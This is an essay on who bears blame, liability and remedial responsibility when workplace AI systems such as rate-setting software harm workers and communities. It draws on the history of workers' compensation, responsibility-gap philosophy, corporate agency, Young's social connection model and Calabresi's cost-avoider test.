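# Who is responsible when AI at work harms workers and communities

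## Harm, blame, liability and repair

Employers use artificial intelligence to assign tasks, set the pace of work, watch for theft and decide whom to hire or dismiss. When such a system harms someone, several parties may have contributed, including the organisation that used it, the company that built it, the worker who operated it and sometimes the injured person. Deciding who is responsible requires some moral philosophy and a good deal of accident law, much of which judges and legislators developed for railways and steel mills.

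In an invented but ordinary case, a warehouse packer works to a rate that software displays on her scanner. A posted safety rule requires two people to lift any heavy box. Nobody nearby is free to help, her rate is slipping, and the system reports slow workers to a manager. She lifts a heavy box alone, strains her back and drops the box on the foot of the man at the next bench.

"Who is responsible?" sounds like one question here. It is at least four.

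The packer's decision to lift alone contributed to the harm, and so did the rate, the automatic reports and the number of people on the shift. Naming one cause does not rule out the others. Calling the harm an "accident" is also a judgment about blame. In *No Simple Fix*, a study of how workplaces respond to AI harms, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) argue that whether people class a harm as an accident ultimately depends on power, and that the label affects how likely anyone is to fix it.

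Blame means holding someone morally at fault for a harm they could and should have avoided. The packer could have waited for help, but whether she should have depends partly on what would have happened to her if she had waited. Philosophers also disagree about how much control and knowledge a person must have to deserve blame.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault. In most of the United States, the employer's insurer would pay for the packer's treatment even if she had lifted foolishly.

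Remedial responsibility is the duty to put a harm right or stop it from happening again, regardless of who was at fault. It tends to fall on whoever can change the conditions. A warehouse packer, for example, cannot change the packing rate. Pressure to act can build before anyone has settled who is to blame. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes union members at a New York warehouse who won a state investigation after injuries there and who say that Amazon ignored state safety laws.

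One could say, without contradiction, that a packer caused a harm, her manager is to blame for it, an insurer is liable for it and the software designers should repair it.

### The parties and the harms

The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system, and in most of these cases it is also the employer. The developer, or vendor, builds or sells the system. A firm that writes its own software is both. Algorithmic management is the use of software, crude or sophisticated, to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. It can fail managers as well as the people under them. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes an AI scheduling system that reportedly failed and caused trouble with managers. Algorithmic management is not always worse than a human boss. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite a survey of food delivery workers in which job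 satisfaction was much lower at Instacart than at other platforms that also managed by algorithm, and research from poorer countries where platforms made informal work more formal.

AI at work can cause harms besides bodily injury. Software can wrongly flag a worker for theft or fraud, or give her a bad score that gets her dismissed. It can discriminate, or take over enough of a job that the employer eliminates the position. Some harms fall on people who never worked for the deployer, such as neighbours of a data centre who face higher utility bills.

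Counting these harms is difficult. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an AI system harmed a worker whose own employer or platform used it. They excluded people hurt by someone else's system, such as a bus driver hit by a self-driving car. They also warn that professionals get journalists' attention more easily than precarious workers do, so the 71 incidents are probably a skewed sample.

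### Two frames, four positions

People can truthfully describe the packer's injury in two ways. The victim frame presents a party mainly as someone harmed and owed protection, as in "a punishing rate wrecked a woman's back." The responsibility frame presents a party mainly as someone who could have acted differently or must now adapt, as in "a packer ignored the lifting rule." Firms can also apply either frame to themselves, and a deployer that bought faulty software may have a fair claim to the victim frame.

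People go wrong when they treat the frames as mutually exclusive, so that any evidence that the packer had a choice counts as evidence against her injury. Whether someone suffered harm and whether they could have prevented it are independent facts. A single dropped box can involve people in all four combinations: harmed and able to prevent it, harmed and unable, unharmed and able, and unharmed and unable.

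| | Could have prevented the harm | Could not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmed** | The packer, who could have waited for help | The man at the next bench |
| **Not harmed** | The manager who set the rate and had seen earlier injury reports | A night-shift worker, at home asleep |

Someone can be more or less able to prevent a harm, and being able to prevent it does not by itself mean they should have. But most of the argument is about cases in the top left cell, and such cases are not rare.

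Crystal Eastman spent a year investigating industrial accidents around Pittsburgh and, in a 1910 speech, *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability*, sorted 526 deaths by who was responsible. She found no one responsible for roughly 30 percent, the dead man or his fellow workmen for another 30 percent, the employer or someone in authority for 30 percent, and both sides for 10 percent. Employers of the time commonly blamed workers' carelessness for about 95 percent of accidents, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's history *Progressive Era Investigations*.

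Eastman said openly that her study was meant to support a demand for new laws, and she classified the deaths largely from inquest evidence. Still, her analysis of the "careless" cases was more careful than the employers' figure. Of the 132 deaths that she found to be the victim's own fault, 47 involved workers who were very young, inexperienced or physically vulnerable. Some of the others were merely inattentive, and Eastman pointed out that human attention is limited and that long hours, heat, noise and "intense speed" reduce it further. She did not defend those who were heedless. Her point about speed would also apply to a packer rushing to keep up with a scanner.

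### The three defences

The courts of Eastman's day largely ignored such distinctions. An injured worker who wanted money had to sue and prove that the employer had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had caused the injury. Employers had a duty to provide a reasonably safe workplace and tools, enough competent colleagues, warnings of unusual hazards, and proper safety rules. But the witnesses usually worked for the employer, and even a worker who proved negligence could lose to any of three defences. *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation* (Williams and Barth, 1973), written for a US national commission, traces the origins of these defences.

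The oldest defense was **contributory negligence**, which came from an English case of 1809. Any lack of ordinary care by the victim that contributed to the injury barred the whole claim. A worker who was 1 percent at fault recovered nothing from an employer who was 99 percent at fault. The packer would recover nothing under this rule because they lifted alone.

Under **assumption of risk**, a worker who took a job accepted its ordinary dangers and any extraordinary ones he knew or should have known about. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, give the example of a steeplejack who trips and falls off a steeple. By the same reasoning, a packer who knew the required work rate when she clocked in could be said to have accepted its dangers.

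The **fellow-servant rule** barred workers from suing their employer over injuries caused by a co-worker. It began in 1837 with the case of a butcher's boy hurt when an overloaded cart broke down, and became entrenched in America with *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Rail Road* in 1842. Farwell was a railway engineer whose train came off the tracks because a switchman had left a switch in the wrong position. He could not recover damages because the switchman was his co-worker, though a passenger hurt in the same derailment probably could have. The rule also barred claims by a factory worker hurt when a packer working nearby dropped a box.

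The defences had a rationale. In *Farwell*, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw reasoned that wages already reflected the dangers of a job and that workers were better placed than the employer to reduce them. Fishback and Kantor explain how the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner later recast this in economic terms. They argued that the rules gave workers a reason to take easy precautions and report dangerous colleagues, and that a worker who knew the risks could bargain for higher pay and use it to buy insurance. But the argument depends on its assumptions. Landes and Posner did not formally model what happens when workers know little about the risk or when going to court is expensive, and both were common.

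Williams and Barth report an estimate that no more than 15 percent of injured workers recovered damages under the common law, although some 70 percent of injuries were related to working conditions or the employer's negligence. Fishback and Kantor report what look like better outcomes for the families of married men killed at work. Across several surveys, about 44 percent of these families got nothing from the employer, and the average payment, counting families who got nothing, was a little over half a year's earnings. The two findings are compatible because most cases never reached a verdict. In Minnesota, 89 percent of fatal cases ended without involving the courts.

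Fishback and Kantor collected surveys in which investigators found the employer negligent in anywhere from almost none to just under half of accidents. Judges who applied the law exactly as written might therefore have left even more families with nothing. Biased courts were part of the problem, but so was the principle that payment depends on fault, because it leaves the injured person to bear the loss when nobody is at fault.

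### The compensation bargain

Legislators first tried to repair the fault system. Georgia abolished the fellow-servant rule for railways in 1855, and by 1907 twenty-six states had passed some kind of employers' liability act. A federal act of 1908, which covered workers on interstate railways, provided that a worker's own negligence would reduce the damages instead of eliminating them. This was an early form of comparative fault, the rule many courts now apply to injury claims to divide damages by each side's percentage of fault. But workers still had to sue and prove the employer's negligence.

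Germany had taken a different approach in 1884 by requiring insurance for injured workers, and Britain followed in 1897 for certain industries. New York passed a compulsory law for dangerous jobs in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Wisconsin's 1911 act was the first in the United States to take effect and stay in force. Mississippi was the last state to adopt such a law, in 1948.

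The case that settled the legality of the exchange shows its terms most clearly. Jacob White, a night watchman guarding construction materials for the New York Central Railroad, died of an accidental injury at work in September 1914. Under a new New York law, a state commission awarded compensation to his widow, Sarah, without asking whose fault the accident was. The railroad objected that this took its property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *New York Central Railroad Company v. Sarah White* (1917). The Court held that a state may set aside the old rules of negligence and the three defences, at least if it provides a reasonably just substitute.

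Under the New York law, an injured worker received a payment on a fixed scale, based on past wages and the severity of the injury, unless the injury was wilful or the accident was due solely to drunkenness. In return, the worker gave up the right to sue the employer for a possibly larger sum. The employer had to pay even when blameless, but the amount was predictable. An employer who failed to insure could be sued and could not use the three defences.

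Labour and business were both unsure about workers' compensation at first. Some labour organisations opposed an early New York bill in 1898, partly because they expected weaker legal defences for employers to bring bigger awards in court. Large railroads were more favourable, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1910. Eastman hoped that a direct and certain cost for each serious accident would push employers towards prevention. That works where preventing an injury costs less than paying for it. A fixed scale also caps what a careless employer has to pay, so the incentive is weaker where safety is expensive.

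The bargain protects the employer from suit, but generally not the vendor, so a worker hurt by defective software or machinery may still sue the company that made it. It also covers only injuries to employees. Contractors usually fall outside it, and it gives no claim to people whom software has wrongly accused or put out of work, or to neighbours of a data centre, so the old questions about fault and proof are still open for all of them.

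The work itself also changed. John Fabian Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* connects the new laws with the rise of scientific management, in which managers took over the details of how people did their jobs. Shaw's rule had made some sense for skilled men with discretion over their work, although Witt notes that Shaw showed little interest in how workplaces ran. It made less sense once someone else dictated each movement. Algorithmic management takes this control further. If software decides what the packer does next and how fast, the claim that she is best placed to prevent the injury needs evidence, and how much discretion she has left will vary by warehouse.

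### What Ryan meant by blaming the victim

Compensation no longer depended on fault, but people still explained injuries by what was wrong with the injured. The psychologist William Ryan named this habit in *Blaming the Victim* (1971), which defined it as "justifying inequality by finding defects in the victims of inequality" (quoted in Time's *victim blaming*, 2013). Ryan's main target was a 1965 government report by Daniel Patrick Moynihan that traced poverty in black neighbourhoods to the supposed breakdown of the black family. He also criticized a Ford Foundation report that attributed slum housing to residents who had not yet adapted to city life, when the money for housing was inadequate.

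Ryan used "victim blaming" to mean something less obvious than the scolding it now suggests. Eurozine's *Embittered subjects* explains that his victim blamers were mostly sympathetic liberals who did not condemn the poor. They located the cause of a problem in the people who suffered from it, and then tried to change those people. Ryan did not think of victims as passive or helpless. He thought economic and political inequality made them victims.

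A warehouse that responds to a series of back injuries with a lifting course and a stretching poster, but leaves the packing rate unchanged, may be blaming the victim in Ryan's sense, even if its managers are kind. Ryan's concept cannot show what caused the injuries, so someone has to examine the rate first. If the rate gave the packer enough time to lift safely and a colleague was free to help, the packer's technique was the problem and the course is the right remedy.

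Feminists took up the phrase in the 1970s on behalf of rape victims, who were often literally blamed, but by the 1990s many American writers were attacking "victim politics". *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?* (Rawlings, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that the tendency to think worse of people whom others have hurt is weakening and may be reversing. Firms therefore cannot assume that the public will lack sympathy for an injured worker, although that sympathy is not guaranteed.

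In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make an argument similar to Ryan's, objecting that companies and commentators turn AI design problems into questions of personal conduct. Their example is OpenAI's small notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which leaves the checking to the user. They accept that users bear some responsibility, and that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing cases an AI made up. But they worry that, because public attention is limited, talk of individual duty crowds out talk of regulation and redress. Their evidence for this comes from studies of climate change, and experiments on framing are needed to test whether the same happens when AI harms people at work.

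## Who deserves blame, and who should repair the harm

A lifting course can be a sensible remedy or a way of blaming injured workers. To tell which, we need to know when a person deserves blame. Philosophers usually set three conditions: the person had some control over what happened, she knew the relevant facts or should have known them, and she had a reasonable alternative. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel lacks control. A nurse who gives the correct dose from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. A bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint has control and knowledge, but no alternative that anyone could fairly ask her to take.

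Ignorance is a problematic excuse because people can choose not to know things. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), an article by consultant Alexandra Frye on the American Philosophical Association's blog, uses philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what we know we don't know) and opaque ignorance (what we cannot yet imagine). Firms have plenty of conscious ignorance about AI. They know that these systems struggle when the world differs from the training data, that historical data contains past biases, and that people change their behaviour around automation. A firm that knows all this and runs no tests cannot later claim to be surprised.

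That seems right, up to a point. Everyone knows that any machine might go wrong, and that knowledge alone can't make every accident blameworthy. For the firm to be to blame, it needs to have had some reason to expect this sort of harm to happen often enough to be worth preventing.

### Four people and one packing rate

Suppose the warehouse bought machine-learning software from a vendor to set the packer's rate. The software raises the target whenever packers keep up, and since August it has raised the target for heavy goods by a fifth. At least four people contributed to her back injury.

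| | Control | Knowledge | Reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | Can cap the target or hire more people | Receives injury figures every quarter | Yes, at some cost in output |
| **Engineer at the vendor** | Designed how the target moves, but not where customers use it | Knows that the tests covered only light parcels | Could have built in a cap or warned the customer |
| **Supervisor** | Can excuse a slow hour, but cannot change the target | Sees people straining every day | Could excuse more hours and complain upwards, at some risk to her own job |
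| **Packer** | Chooses whether to lift | Knows the lifting rule and her own back | Could wait for help and appear in the report |

On these facts the executive has the weakest excuse, but small changes to the story would shift the blame. If the vendor had promised her that the target could never rise by more than 5 percent, and had kept quiet about injuries at other warehouses, she would have been deceived and would have a real grievance. If three packers had told the supervisor about back pain and she had reported none of it, the supervisor would deserve a good part of the blame. If a colleague had been standing idle two metres away, the packer's plea that she was under pressure would be weak.

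The safety policy may well name the supervisor as the person responsible for injuries on her shift. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how accountability for AI fails, uses the term "nominal responsibility" when someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. A job title is therefore poor evidence of control. A record of what happened the last time a supervisor asked for a lower target would be better evidence.

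### Many hands

Real systems involve far more than four people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this "the problem of many hands". Porter, Ryan and colleagues describe AI as a case of it, because so many people influence a system's behaviour that attributing responsibility to any one of them is very hard. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) lists the people involved in a single crash of a self-driving vehicle as software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the people in the car, and calls the list an oversimplification.

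Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. A hundred people who are responsible for the same harm do not each bear only one percent of the blame. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible.

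Cases in which no single contribution would have been enough to cause the harm are harder and probably more common. In Kiener's example, Carol writes driving software that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan fits his car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, which it would not have done without both the software and the tyres. How much responsibility Carol and Dan each have depends on one's theory of causation. If causing something means supplying the energy for it, each did less than an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill by itself. If it means making a difference, each did more, because the crash needed both of them, whereas the assassins' victim would have died anyway. Kiener concludes that both must answer for their part whichever theory is correct.

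Having many contributors does not excuse any of them, but it makes the facts hard to find. An injured packer can't discover from the warehouse floor who tested the software or what they tested it on, and the people who could tell her have little reason to. Better records would not resolve every case, because sometimes each person made a small, sensible decision and those decisions together caused an injury.

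### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that no one can rightly be held responsible for what some machines do.

1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, and control requires being able to foresee how it will behave.
2. The rules that govern a learning machine change as it runs, and nobody can read off what a neural network has stored. Its maker therefore cannot predict its behaviour in a particular case or find every error in advance.
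3. A machine that learns by trial and error on the job will make errors on the job. They are part of how it works, and a more careful programmer could not remove them.
4. The operator often cannot step in either, because the machine works too fast, has better information than she does, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

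So there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly bear responsibility. One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift in an office tower, which learns traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Another is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Asking a specialist to check each diagnosis wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine is needed only where no specialist is available.

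Matthias's argument allows losses of this kind to be shared rather than left with the people who suffer them. In his example, a remotely operated Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. Workers' compensation already does something similar for employees. The gap he described is in blame and the parts of the law that depend on it.

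He also conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer who cannot be held responsible for a particular executive being stranded might still be responsible for selling lifts of that type, if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. Much of the later debate is about how far that concession extends.

### Choosing an unpredictable machine

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, give the obvious reply, which they credit to Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson. The people who deployed the system may not have been able to foresee the particular harm, but they knew the system was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops this point for military commanders and begins to extend it to superiors in general. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may not control which target it strikes, but he does decide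 whether to expose anyone to the risk. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* places the choice even earlier. If people release machines for which no human is responsible, they will have decided to trust the algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility.

Matthias anticipated something like this. He allowed that a maker might know that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, but said that this figure guarantees nothing about any one lift and so does not help to settle responsibility. His conclusion seems wrong, at least for employers. If a firm screens 10,000 honest workers for stolen goods with bag-checking software that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest workers, it will accuse about 100 of them. The firm can't know beforehand who they will be, but it can know roughly how many, and it can decide whether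 to go ahead and what to do for those it wrongly accuses.

The premise that the system learns while in use is also weaker for ordinary workplace software than for Matthias's lifts. A vendor that retrains its model twice a year and doesn't change it in between can test each version before releasing it to customers.

Deploying an unpredictable system is not wrong in itself, since human supervisors are unpredictable too. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that the more a medical system outperforms doctors, the stronger the moral case for working with it or even deferring to it, so refusing to use it would seriously harm patients. A fair judgment of the deployer would depend on how the new system's risk compares with that of the system it replaced, which cheap precautions the firm skipped, and who benefited. Patients who risk a wrong diagnosis also benefit from the system's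 better average performance, but a packer put at risk by a faster work rate may gain nothing from it, in which case the firm has more to justify.

In some cases where AI is said to leave a gap in responsibility, finding out who knew what is enough to settle who is to blame. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved, that it knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate, and that it counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still open in April 2026. If the allegations are true, the company can be blamed without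 anyone understanding how the model works internally. If the company's account is true, blame depends more on what the reviewers did and how freely they could disagree with the tool. Killoran and Park point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can also rarely trace every cause, but still assign responsibility for decisions about design and use.

### Denying the gap, or moving it

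Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, which rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises Tigard's argument. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's act to a human, there is no gap. If we cannot, there is no fitting target, and it was a mistake to demand one.

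The argument is neat, but it gives the injured person very little. Matthias complained that justice seems to us to require someone to answer for the harm, yet no suitable person exists. Telling the packer that her demand is ill-founded only restates her problem. Tigard makes a more useful point elsewhere. Vallor and Vierkant report his observation that people already hold one another to account for things that cannot answer for themselves, such as dogs that bite, and that much of this practice aims at better conduct in future. He even allows that some kinds of responsibility might apply to machines. Killoran and Park reject that because machines lack moral understanding and cannot make amends. An AI engineering manager who took part in *No One to Blame* said more bluntly that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." Killoran and Park also worry that institutions will use the supposed agent to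 avoid blame.

At the other extreme, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a formal proof that accountability is impossible in some collectives of humans and AI agents. The proof applies only where its conditions hold, so anyone using it to excuse a warehouse operator would have to show that the warehouse meets them. That seems unlikely where a single employer sets the goals, writes the rules and can switch the system off.

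Vallor and Vierkant agree that there is a responsibility gap, but they think AI creates it by reducing professionals' exposure to the consequences of their mistakes. They note that people often fail the tests of knowledge and control even without a machine. Hunger, fatigue and unnoticed bias affect our choices, though psychologists dispute how well some of these findings replicate. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may be unable to say why, even in hindsight, yet she is still plainly responsible. She also faces her patient, and her reputation, licence and conscience are at stake. If she instead worked in a back office, sampling a diagnostic system's output every few weeks and never meeting a patient, the patient's injury would be the same, but nobody would be in a position to feel the force of his anger and change because of it.

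Warehouses fit this description rather well. The packer's supervisor has to look at her, whereas the engineer who wrote the rate adjustment may live in another country and never learn that she exists. If Vallor and Vierkant are right, the gap would close only if someone with the power to change the algorithm had something to lose. A better explanation of the algorithm would not close it. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction. Nearly twenty years after his paper, he told The Irish Times in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

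### Can a company deserve blame?

Blaming a company might mean blaming its executives or blaming the company itself. The philosopher Peter French defended the second idea in a 1979 paper, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. French argued that a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of its chain of command and its rules for what counts as a company decision. This structure combines what many people want and believe into a policy with its own reasons. On this view, blaming a company need not be shorthand for blaming the people in it, as it is with a crowd, which has no such structure.

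Christian List and Philip Pettit made the idea more precise in *Group Agency* (2011), using a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers must decide whether to deploy the rate-setting system. Company policy is to deploy it if and only if it is accurate and workers can override it.

| | Is it accurate? | Can workers override it? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations manager** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
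| **Personnel manager** | Yes | No | No |
| **Safety manager** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three managers vote directly on whether to deploy the system, they reject it two to one. But the minutes would then record that the firm considers the system accurate, considers it open to override, has a policy of deploying such systems, and refuses to deploy this one. A firm that has to give reasons to a board or a regulator will want to avoid that inconsistency, so its managers vote on the two factual questions instead and apply the policy to the results. A majority answers yes to both questions, so the firm deploys a system that two of the three managers think it should not deploy.

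Suppose the system then injures people because nobody presses the override button, since workers who press it lose their bonus. The personnel manager, who was right about the override, opposed deployment, as did the safety manager, who was wrong about it. The operations manager favoured deployment but had only one of the three votes. Each may have judged the evidence carefully, yet the firm adopted a policy that most of them rejected.

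List and Pettit conclude that a group can hold a view that is not simply the sum of its members' views, and that it can deserve blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can weigh the evidence, and controls what it does. They also worry that if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that harm occurred but no individual was guilty enough to blame. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because English law then allowed a conviction only if a senior person was individually guilty.

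Manuel Velasquez has been the most persistent critic of this view, in papers from 1983 and 2003. He argues that blame belongs to whoever formed an intention and carried it out with their own body, and a company has neither a mind nor a body. He considers talk of what a company "intends" a figure of speech, and a dangerous one, because guilty managers can hide behind it while shareholders and staff who did nothing bear the penalty. If a fine is large enough to hurt the warehouse, for example, the packer might lose her job.

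Velasquez could also point out that the three managers could all see the last column of the table. They knew the procedure was about to produce a result that most of them opposed, and any of them could have asked to reconsider the override button before signing. That answer works when three people sit in one room, but less well when different committees settle each question months apart, under a ten-year-old policy whose author has retired.

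Better procedures may not remove the difficulty entirely. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this type. Any procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and also avoids "fragmentation" (roughly, different people answering for different features of the same outcome) must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides. A firm could appoint such a person, and some do name a single executive as accountable for AI, but the appointment helps only if that executive has real power to say no.

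Even if companies can deserve blame, it does not follow that every group of people involved with an AI system can. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues against holding a system's makers responsible as a group, because they are connected only by their involvement with the same machine, and they join, leave and change roles. This is a fair objection to treating a vendor, its subcontractors and their customers as one group, but a much weaker objection to blaming an employer with a board, a budget and a written policy. Blaming the employer also does not reduce the blame its managers can deserve, if responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. Vallor and Vierkant warn that a corporate fine will not satisfy victims of grave harms if no particular person is blamed.

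### Answering for harm without fault

Suppose an honest investigation finds nobody to blame. The packer still has a bad back and the target is still too high.

Kiener argues that some responsibility remains even when the person who caused a harm was not at fault. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, though it might be short. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they fully met that duty. Unlike strict liability in law, it need not involve paying compensation, and the person's answer can clear them of blame.

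On this account, the executive and the engineer owe the packer an answer, and the packer owes one to the man whose foot she hurt. That seems right, and saying that she owes an answer too does not seem to concede anything to the firm.

Answering for harm can involve more than explaining it. Vallor and Vierkant give the case of someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a stranger scrape it. She is not to blame, but she should still help her friend make the police report. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, holds that computing professionals have to take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Frye argues that even when nobody could have foreseen the outcome, a firm owes a quick remedy, open communication, fair compensation, and changes that make a repeat less likely. If the firm does none of these, it becomes blameworthy for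 that failure, whether or not it was to blame for the original injury.

### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went furthest in separating repair from blame, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. She was thinking of harms such as sweatshop labour and homelessness, which arise when very many people pursue ordinary aims within accepted rules. Under the usual approach, which she called the liability model, finding a culprit absolves everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process has a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing it, and nobody can fulfil that responsibility alone.

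People obviously can't work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young offered four parameters for deciding who should do what.

- **Power** is the ability to influence the process. A retailer whose delivery promises drive the pace of several warehouses has a lot of it.
- **Privilege** means benefiting from the process. Customers who get cheap next-day parcels are privileged in this sense, though any one of them has almost no power.
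- **Interest** means having a stake in change. The packers have the greatest interest of anyone, and so Young counted victims among the responsible.
- **Collective ability** is the capacity to act through an existing organisation, such as a union, a church or a trade association, without having to build one first.

Young's sort of responsibility carries no fault, so including the victims does not mean blaming them. She included them partly because people who suffer an injustice know things about it that sympathetic outsiders do not, and outsiders who act without them often make mistakes.

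Many readers have objected that this lets wrongdoers escape blame. A retailer whose only duty is to do better from now on could do nothing for ten years and still have only that duty. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum argued that someone who had a responsibility to act and let the time pass is guilty of having failed to act, and that Young was wrong to resist saying so.

Nussbaum's correction seems sound, and it makes the model more useful at work. The executive may be blameless when the first injury report arrives, but she has power over the target, so she has a duty to look into it. By the fourth report she is no longer blameless. Young also limited the damage by keeping the liability model for people who break rules or act maliciously. A firm should not describe its own packing rate as a structural problem involving everybody, because somebody at the firm chose the software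 and can change the settings.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Young's parameters do not determine how much anyone should spend. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a rule for deciding this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Where possible, it should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, regardless of fault. That party will then compare the cost of the precaution with the cost of the injuries and choose the smaller.

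Imagine that 200 packers suffer 20 back injuries a year, each costing $30,000 in treatment, lost work and pain, for a yearly total of $600,000. Either side could take a precaution.

| | Yearly cost of precaution | Injuries prevented | Saving on injuries | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm installs hoists for heavy boxes** | $150,000 | 15 | $450,000 | $10,000 |
| **Each packer always waits for a partner** | $400,000 | 10 | $300,000 | $40,000 |

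As a precaution, waiting uses up $2,000 of each packer's working time, which is more than it saves. If the law leaves the loss with the packers, even perfectly informed ones will keep lifting alone, and the $600,000 of injuries will continue. If the firm has to pay for injuries, it will buy the hoists for $150,000. Five injuries will remain, costing another $150,000, so the total will fall by half to $300,000.

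The rule can also favour the firm. Suppose cracked pallets cause four injuries a year. Packers could report the cracks they see for about $5,000 worth of their time, while inspectors who would catch the same cracks would cost the firm $100,000, so the packers are the cheaper avoiders. But in a later paper, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff ask who is best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. That question matters a great deal with algorithmic management, because the firm has every worker's scan times and injury records in one database, while a packer knows only about her own sore back and what she hears from coworkers. And if her scanner counts the minute she spends reporting a pallet as idle time, the firm is discouraging the cheaper precaution.

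The usual objection is that this test does not establish who deserves blame. The cheapest avoider may have done nothing wrong, and a reckless party may escape responsibility because its precautions cost more. The test can also shift responsibility onto poorer people because their time costs less. If packers earned a fifth as much, their waiting time would cost $80,000, or $8,000 per injury prevented, while imported hoists would cost the same as before. The packers would become the cheaper avoiders, even though nothing about who created the danger would have changed. Calabresi treated justice as a constraint, so an efficient rule could be rejected as unjust. His test is a good guide to where prevention should happen, but we still need the conditions about control, knowledge and alternatives to decide who deserves blame.

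### When workers should check or refuse

Workers sometimes meet those conditions. In the example from Maitra and colleagues, the lawyers who cited invented cases had the training to check them and full control over what they filed. A supervisor who has an hour and a full file but confirms an automated dismissal without opening the file has no better excuse. If the firm gives her thirty seconds and no file, we can infer little about her from her signature. She is then at risk of becoming what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled.

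The duty to check is strongest when the worker can see something the system does not detect and somebody else will get hurt. For example, routing software might send a forklift driver down an aisle where he can see people walking but the software has no record of them. He should stop, even if stopping lowers his score. If he would lose his job for stopping, we should blame him less for driving on and blame the firm more, but he would still owe the people in the aisle something. A packer who risks only her own back has more freedom to decide for herself.

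Refusing alone is risky for a worker, and firms know it. The risk to each person is smaller when many refuse together, which is one reason Young counted collective ability as a source of responsibility. A worker who could not fairly be expected to defy the rate by herself might still reasonably be expected to sign a petition against it.

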